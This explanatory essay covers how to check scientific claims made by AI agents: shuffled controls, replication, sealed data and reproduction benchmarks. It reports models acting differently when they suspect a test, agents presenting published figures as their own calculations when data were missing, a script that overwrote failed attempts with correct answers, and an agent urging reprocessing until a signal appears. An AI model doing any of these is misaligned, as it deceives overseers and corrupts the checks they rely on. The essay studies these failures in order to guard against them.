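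The developers' evaluation of Kosmos was more favourable. Mitchener and colleagues reported that experts found 79.4% of the 102 statements accurate overall, and 82.1% of those based on the literature alone. The 57.9% given earlier for statements that combined analysis with literature comes from only 19 statements, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 80%. The experts did not see Kosmos's code or citations, which made their checks more independent, but all the statements came from three reports that the developers considered representative.

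The two evaluations conflict less than they appear to. The developers' experts counted a statement from data analysis as accurate if they could reproduce it, and the correlation of −0.40 in four cell lines is reproducible. Nusrat and Nusrat tested whether the results stood out from chance. The developers also reported that longer runs produced more findings that scientists considered valuable. An average run includes 166 data-analysis tasks, so longer runs probably produce more false findings too, and runs on shuffled data could show how fast that number grows.

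### OpenScientist and a shuffled myeloma dataset

Roberts and colleagues included a negative control when they tested their agent, OpenScientist. They first gave it gene-activity data from 99 samples covering the stages of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. It proposed four hypotheses, including one that the critical change occurs between MGUS, an early and usually harmless condition, and the next stage, smouldering myeloma. The team then asked it to test the hypotheses on 162 samples from another source, and on a copy of those samples with the disease stages shuffled. They did not tell the agent about the shuffle.

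In the outside samples, OpenScientist rejected its own hypothesis about the critical change. Only 268 genes differed between MGUS and smouldering myeloma, compared with 615 between healthy cells and MGUS. It found support for the other three hypotheses, though one of them, that many genes change as the disease progresses, would be true of most cancers.

Across all pairs of stages, the agent found 6,653 differences in gene activity in the real data and 582 in the shuffled copy. The contrast is encouraging, but 582 is a lot for data with no real differences. In 40% of the shuffled comparisons, more than 50 genes appeared to differ. If the agent's correction had held the false discovery rate at 5%, we would expect at most about one in 20 of these comparisons to produce any significant genes. The shuffle may have been unlucky, since genes vary together and the comparisons overlap, or the agent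 may have used an unsuitable test. Roberts and colleagues list poor statistical treatment of this type of data among the agent's known faults. A single shuffle is inconclusive because the empirical p-value from one null run cannot go below 0.5.

The team acknowledged that some hypotheses remained "statistically supported" in the randomised data, but it was too generous on two other points. In the shuffled copy, as in the real data, the change from healthy cells to MGUS was larger than the next one (112 genes against 27), and the team treated this as a second confirmation. Shuffled stages contain no biology, so a pattern that persists in them should be doubted. The team also praised the agent for noticing that the shuffled data had an unusually weak signal. But the agent advised processing the data differently "to recover biological signal", which assumes there was a signal to recover, and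 reprocessing data until an effect appears is a specification search.

Frontier's *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (2026) summarises the version published in *Nature Medicine* in November 2026, which describes the signal in the randomised controls as "attenuated", meaning weaker but not absent. It also reports a blinded comparison in which the agent's preplanned analysis of protein data agreed with an independent human analysis.

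### Agents that recognise a test

OpenScientist detected a problem with the shuffled data but did not identify what it was. A more capable model might detect that it was being tested and work more carefully than usual. The shuffled runs would then contain too few false claims, making the real result look stronger than it is. Suppose 40 of 199 shuffled runs would normally match the real result, giving a p-value of 0.205. If the agent detects the test and makes only a fifth as many false claims, eight runs match and the p-value falls to 0.045.

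Models often consider whether they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

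A model that considers that it might be in a test sometimes seems to behave differently. In a small experiment that its author calls very tentative, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. Anthropic's audit linked awareness of testing to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts from Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little or no indication of how large the effect was or whether it improved behaviour. None of these tests used shuffled scientific data, so the size of the problem there is unknown.

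The ranking can mislead if the agent behaves differently in the shuffled runs than in the real one. An agent that suspects a test in every run is therefore less of a problem than one that suspects a test only when the data look odd. Models can also mistake real situations for artificial ones. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that real people were part of a simulation.

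The overseer should therefore make the shuffled data hard to tell apart from real data. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) warns that inconsistencies in test data can reveal a test. Shuffling only the diagnoses creates such inconsistencies, because people taking antidepressants would no longer be more likely to have a diagnosis of depression. A better method would be to leave each health record intact and move each person's complete DNA data to someone else's record. This preserves the patterns within each kind of data and breaks only the links between them. Even this may fail with a public dataset, because the agent might remember the original results.

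Negative-control outcomes are harder for an agent to recognise as a test, because the data are real and unaltered. The agent may still recognise that a link is implausible and not report one for that reason. Neutral column names would hide what the variables are, but the real run would need them too, and the agent could then no longer use the literature to interpret its findings.

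## Independent replication of AI claims

Shuffled runs and control outcomes show how an agent behaves on data the overseer already has. A claim that passes both checks still depends on one set of participants, one way of measuring them and usually one model. The replication criteria that geneticists agreed on in 2007 mostly cover the sample, the variant and the statistics, and barely address who does the analysis. Who does the analysis matters more with agents, because the second team may be the same model running the same prompt again.

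### What has to be new

An error survives a replication if both studies share its cause, so the overseer should ask what the two have in common.

| Shared by both studies | Errors that can survive |
|---|---|
| Participants | Chance results and those of a specification search |
| Method of recruitment | Confounding, such as population stratification |
| Measurement | Misread variants, badly worded questionnaires |
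| Person who decides what to report | Selective reporting |
| Model that does the analysis | Coding errors, unsuitable tests, answers from memory |

If the overseer can change only one of these, they should usually change the participants, because chance and specification search probably produced most of the false candidate-gene associations. But new participants are not always enough, as the faulty chips in the longevity study's second sample showed.

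A 2022 study provides some direct evidence that independence matters. Researchers used software to extract thousands of published claims about which genes raise or lower the activity of others, then compared them with a large experiment that had altered genes' activity in 77 types of cell. Claims matched the experiment more often when several separate research communities had made them, and less often when the supporting papers shared authors, institutions and references. The prestige of the journal or university made no difference. The evidence is limited because only about 80 of some 260 interactions in the test data had support from more than one community. Claims that attract many communities may also be easier to get right.

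### Sealed data

Sealed data are measurements that nobody can look at before committing to a claim and a test. Their holder should have no stake in the result, which rules out the AI agent, its user and its developer. A biobank or data archive would be a natural choice, since many already control access to individual records. This arrangement is an inference from the experience of statistical genetics, not an established practice.

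Before the holder opens the data, the overseer should fix:

1. the claim, including the variant, the allele, the outcome and the direction of the effect;
2. the rules for who counts as having depression, whom to exclude and what to adjust for;
3. the finished code, which the holder first runs on a shuffled copy of the sealed data so that any bugs come out before anyone sees a real result;
4. the results that would count as success and as failure, including the smallest effect worth finding;
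5. a commitment to publish the answer either way.

The holder then runs the code once.

The fourth item determines how much data to seal. The agent in the depression example found a gap of three percentage points in allele frequency. A replication needs about 1,900 people in each group to have 80% power to detect that gap. But the winner's curse has probably inflated the gap. If the true gap is 1.5 points, the replication needs about 7,400 people in each group, and a failure in the smaller sample would not show that the claim was false.

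Sealed data also become less reliable as a test with repeated use, as any holdout set does. The data holder therefore has to count submissions, including different versions of the same claim, and make the threshold stricter as the count grows.

Nobody can withhold a public dataset for later testing, but surveys that run in rounds provide new data. An overseer could register a claim based on the existing rounds of NHANES and test it on the next one. This would remove chance findings, but an association confounded by poverty would probably appear again.

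### Why ten copies of one model are not ten replicators

Running an agent ten times is cheap, and ten matching answers look convincing. How much they are worth depends on whether the runs make the same mistakes. Suppose n agents estimate the same effect with equal accuracy, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

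independent estimates. With ten agents and ρ at 0.5, this is 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8.

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Worth of 10 agents | Worth of 100 agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The formula is standard statistics, but applying it to AI replicators is an inference, and the value of 0.5 is only an illustration.

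Unanimous verdicts can mislead even more than averages. If each of ten agents wrongly confirms a false claim 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten confirm it is about one in ten million. If instead the agents share whatever leads to the verdict in half of all cases, so that in those cases they are all right or all wrong together, the correlation is again 0.5 and the chance that all ten confirm the false claim is about one in ten.

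An agent assigned to review other agents' work is not necessarily independent of them. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026), a newsletter on AI in science, summarises an account by Yue Shen, whose team used separate agents to coordinate, carry out and review protein designs. The reviewer helped, but it did not guarantee correct results because the agents shared assumptions. Some systems therefore mix models from different developers. MoltJournal, an experimental preprint server for AI agents, draws its review panels from different model families where it can. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a system in which a reviewer from another model family reruns each study from its records before the first agent revises the paper.

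Using a mix of models should lower ρ, but it may not fall to zero, because models from different developers learn from much of the same text. Mixing models also doesn't correct errors in the data. Ten unrelated models analysing the 2,000 people in the depression example could all find the gap that ancestry produced.

### Rerunning published analyses

Agents now do reproduction better than any other part of checking. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex the data and code behind 54 social science papers and asked for 221 specific results. Their test, SocSci-Repro-Bench, left out the papers' titles and authors' names. It included only results that came out the same each time a person ran the code, plus ten for which data or code were missing. For those ten, the correct answer was that reproduction was impossible.

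The agents ran under three conditions. In the first they had only the data and code, and in the second they also had the published paper. In the third they had the paper and a prompt telling them to explore other defensible analyses and pick the results closest to the published ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three runs.

| Condition | Claude Code, all tasks | Codex, all tasks | Claude Code, impossible tasks | Codex, impossible tasks |
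|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 93.4 | 62.1 | 100 | 100 |
| With the paper | 94.5 | 65.4 | 63.3 | 90 |
| With the paper and the confirmatory prompt | 94.1 | 74.1 | 70 | 60 |

Much of the difference between the agents came from how they handled broken code. Archived code often contains file paths that exist only on its author's computer or depends on missing software. Claude Code repaired every such problem, while Codex produced no answer for 17.8% of the tasks. Progress has been fast. A year earlier, *REPRO-Bench* (2025) tested whether agents could judge the reproducibility of 112 social science papers, and Alizadeh and colleagues report that the best agent was right 36.6% of the time.

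The last two columns matter most to an overseer. When data were missing, agents that had the paper sometimes reported the published number as if they had calculated it. The confirmatory prompt made this clearly worse only for Codex, which went from 27 correct answers in 30 attempts to 18. Claude Code had already fallen to 19 with the paper alone and got 21 with the prompt. These figures are rough because there were only ten tasks, but an agent that checks a claim should still be given the question without the expected answer.

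Tests that hide a study's answer from AI agents may also need to hide the study's title and authors. On an older set of tasks, Claude Code and Codex got everything right when they could see titles and authors. With those removed, Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%, which suggests that they had been recalling or inferring some of the answers.

### Repeating an experiment from its description

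A harder task is to redo an experiment from the written paper, without its code. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) presents 310 such tasks, built from 100 papers on machine learning and its uses in science. In each task, one results figure is removed from a paper, and the agent has an hour and part of a GPU to produce its own version, on a smaller scale if necessary. The paper also introduces Faraday, a fairly small model trained for this work, which hands the programming to OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5. On papers from fields outside its training, Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of the tasks.

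Falck and colleagues call this replication, but in the terms used for genetics it lies between reproduction and replication. The agent writes new code, which could expose a mistake in the original program, though it may use the same public datasets as the paper.

One doubt about the scoring is that GPT-5.5 both did Faraday's programming and judged the results. Human experts did agree that Faraday was better on a selection of the attempts where the judge had preferred it. Another doubt is that the judge awarded points for how closely the new figure matched the original and how well it supported the paper's claim. It also awarded points for faithful experiments and scientific integrity, but an agent rewarded for supporting claims may still learn to confirm them. All 100 papers were well known, and most of their findings presumably hold up, so high scores are weak evidence of how Faraday would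 treat a false one.

*ReplicatorBench* (2026) comes closer to true replication. It contains 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences, and the agent has to find new data to test them. It divides each attempt into three stages, with 3,128 checkpoints in all, and gives partial credit. It can therefore distinguish an agent that chooses unsuitable data from one that chooses suitable data but makes a mistake in the analysis.

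### A society of 936 agents

*A Society of AI Scientists* (Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, November 2026) describes the largest trial of agents checking one another. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories shared a preprint server and wrote 936 studies. Maier (2026) gives a detailed account in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Most of the studies involved training or examining small language models, so other agents could check the results by running code, which is rarely possible for an association in health records.

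Agents that recomputed headline results from saved output files reproduced every claim they tested. This is a weak form of reproduction, because saved output can be wrong. One of the studies used a script that overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer, so anyone who recalculated the score from its output would have got the same inflated number. An agent acting as a journal editor found the problem by reading the code, and found similar faults in two other submissions within 15 minutes. Soon after the editor's warning, another agent checked its own study, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, that study's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was not significant.

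Referees that read only the text did much worse. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, in which the agents had disclosed the limitation. One editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the deposited data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 overturned the main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. Written criticism from an agent is therefore a useful source of tests, but does not reliably show that a finding is wrong.

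Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the AI agents had produced rigorous research, but that claim deserves some caution. In the comparison with human preprints, two Gemini models scored the papers from their text alone, and the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Elsewhere in the project, all 21 text-only judges that the team checked failed a simple test with scrambled text. Interpretation was also poor, as 68% of the 552 abstracts reporting null results presented a non-significant result as proof of no effect.

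The experiment offers one hopeful contrast with candidate-gene research. Once null results earned the same credit as positive ones, agents cited them just as often. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, compared with 96% of first reports in Duncan and Keller's survey.

### Critics without new evidence

Some systems have one agent criticise another's claim instead of rerunning the work. *Propose, Critique, Falsify* tested this arrangement with five models on biomedical claims, simulated experiments and judgements of scientific novelty. Such criticism tests neither reproduction nor replication, because the critics judge a claim without repeating the analysis or collecting new data.

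As critics, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o tended to answer "uncertain", which avoided false discoveries but missed many true claims. In many conditions they accepted no claims, so the false discovery rate was undefined. GPT-5.4 accepted nearly every claim, and 75% of those it accepted were false. A critic that accepts nearly everything has a false discovery rate close to the share of claims that were false to begin with, so GPT-5.4's criticism achieved almost nothing.

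Repeatedly asking a model to revise its own answer raised the false discovery rate for every model tested. An overseer cannot correct for these tendencies with one general rule, because different models have opposite tendencies. Testing each critic first on claims already known to be true or false would be safer.

### Confirmation in the laboratory

Fa and Culjak argue that in much of empirical science, the real test of a claim is against nature rather than through analysis. A laboratory experiment produces data that did not exist when an AI agent made its prediction, and is usually quicker than recruiting thousands of patients.

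Three well-known tests have compared proposals from Google's Co-Scientist with laboratory results. Gottweis and colleagues reported that drugs it had proposed for acute myeloid leukaemia inhibited cancer cells at doses doctors could realistically use. Drugs aimed at targets it had proposed for liver scarring reduced signs of scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells. Its proposed explanation of how certain pieces of viral DNA spread between species of bacteria matched a then-unpublished experimental result from a team at Imperial College London.

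These results show that the system can produce ideas worth testing, but they don't show how often it does so, because specialists chose which proposals to test. Some of the leukaemia candidates were already cancer drugs, so a fair test would compare them with other cancer drugs picked at random, much as Nusrat and Nusrat compared Kosmos's genes with random ones. Cells in a dish also respond to many drugs that fail in patients. The reasoning behind the bacterial result is impressive, but the system could draw on the team's earlier papers, which contained parts of the answer.

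Protein design gives clearer success rates because laboratories can test many designs at once. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes proteins that Claude models designed to attach to 15 targets. More than 20% of the designs worked, but the rate varied from 90% for one target to zero for another, so the average is a poor guide to any single design. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, two outside laboratories tested the designs and Anthropic reported the results, so only the testing was independent.

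### The dispute over Anthropic's discovery

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced the first finding from its new biology laboratory. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) stated that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

央广网's *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how about 950 agents worked for 21 hours to narrow nearly 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, to some 3,500 candidates and then to 20. One agent found a row of regularly spaced repeats in the DNA beside an unusual enzyme in a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. It compared the repeats with known families, searched the literature and passed the case to human reviewers. Similar repeats in bacteria led scientists to the gene-editing technology CRISPR.

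Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that each repeated unit is about 200 letters long and that the row of repeats lies next to the enzyme and a partner gene. Human scientists at the company found that the repeats are highly active during infection and yield separate pieces of RNA. Nobody yet knows what the system does.

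Feng Zhang, one of the pioneers of CRISPR, reviewed the material and called it an exciting example of agents contributing to biology. Other biologists were annoyed. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* explains that the agents had found a pattern around a known enzyme, not a new sequence. One biologist argued in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery is working out what it does.

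Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen then said his team had found the pattern first. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) dates the earlier research to 2022, and Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) identifies it as unpublished doctoral work. The team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from those conversations. Anthropic denied this, and Mestre said he would stop using Claude, as *Media Monitor* (2026) reported.

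The dispute mixes three claims that need different checks. The first is that the pattern exists, which is hardly in doubt because anyone can look for the repeats in the DNA. If Mestre's team did find them separately, that is further confirmation. The second is that the pattern was new. A literature search cannot establish this, because it misses unpublished work. The third is that the system does something important, which only more experiments can settle. Some of the nearly 200,000 enzymes will have odd surroundings, so odd surroundings alone are weak evidence of a useful function.

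Whether Claude learned from Mestre's conversations matters for credit and for judging what agents can find unaided. More generally, if a model may have had access to someone's unpublished result, a matching result from the model doesn't count as an independent finding.

### Which claims to replicate

Replicating a claim with new participants costs far more than having machines review it. The agents' journal in the 936-agent experiment handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. If it costs $200 to recruit, interview and genotype one person, the smaller replication of the depression claim, with 1,900 people in each group, would cost $760,000. OpenScientist can produce another claim for less than $10, so nobody can afford to replicate everything that agents report.

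Checks that take little effort should therefore come first. Suppose an overseer receives 100 claims, ten of them true. Reproduction, shuffled runs and negative controls might remove 80% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. The table compares replicating every claim with replicating only those that remain, assuming 80% power and a significance threshold of 0.05.

| | Replicate all | Replicate after cheap checks |
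|---|---|---|
| Replications needed | 100 | 27 |
| True claims confirmed | 8 | about 7 |
| False claims confirmed | 4 or 5 | about 1 |

The screening percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that false claims that pass screening are no more likely than other false claims to pass replication. A confounder that affects both stages would violate this assumption.

For each claim that passes, the overseer should consider what would happen if it were wrong. A claim deserves a full replication if it would change how doctors treat patients or if many later studies would build on it, as they did on 5-HTTLPR. If a wrong claim would only lead a laboratory to spend a week testing a gene in cells, that test is the easiest replication. Many other claims need no replication as long as everyone treats them as leads.

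### When no second dataset exists

Some claims concern a rare disease with a few hundred known patients, or an event that happened once. Splitting the data at random leaves any shared bias in both halves and makes each half small. In the depression example, a test on half of the 2,000 participants would have only about a 30% chance of detecting a true gap of three points.

Splitting the data by hospital, region or year is more informative, provided that the suspected confounder varies between the parts. If the allele is more common among people with depression in each of ten hospitals that serve very different populations, a single mixture of ancestries is a less likely explanation. The agent must not have used these divisions in its search. Each hospital will give an imprecise estimate, so the overseer should compare the size and direction of the effects rather than count how many are significant.

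The overseer can also test other consequences of the claim. If the allele raises the risk of depression, people who carry it should have depression more often than their siblings who don't. If the allele works by changing the activity of the gene, that activity should differ in the laboratory between cells with one allele and cells with the other. These tests have different weaknesses from the original study, so a single confounder is unlikely to explain all the results. But a difference between the cells would not show that the allele affects depression.

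If only one dataset exists, several analysts, human or AI, could also analyze it separately without seeing the first result. Their agreement would make a coding error or an unusual choice of method a less likely explanation, but it would not make chance or confounding less likely. If a decision cannot wait for better evidence, the overseer can choose an option that is easy to reverse, record the claim as unreplicated, and state in advance what new data would confirm or refute it.
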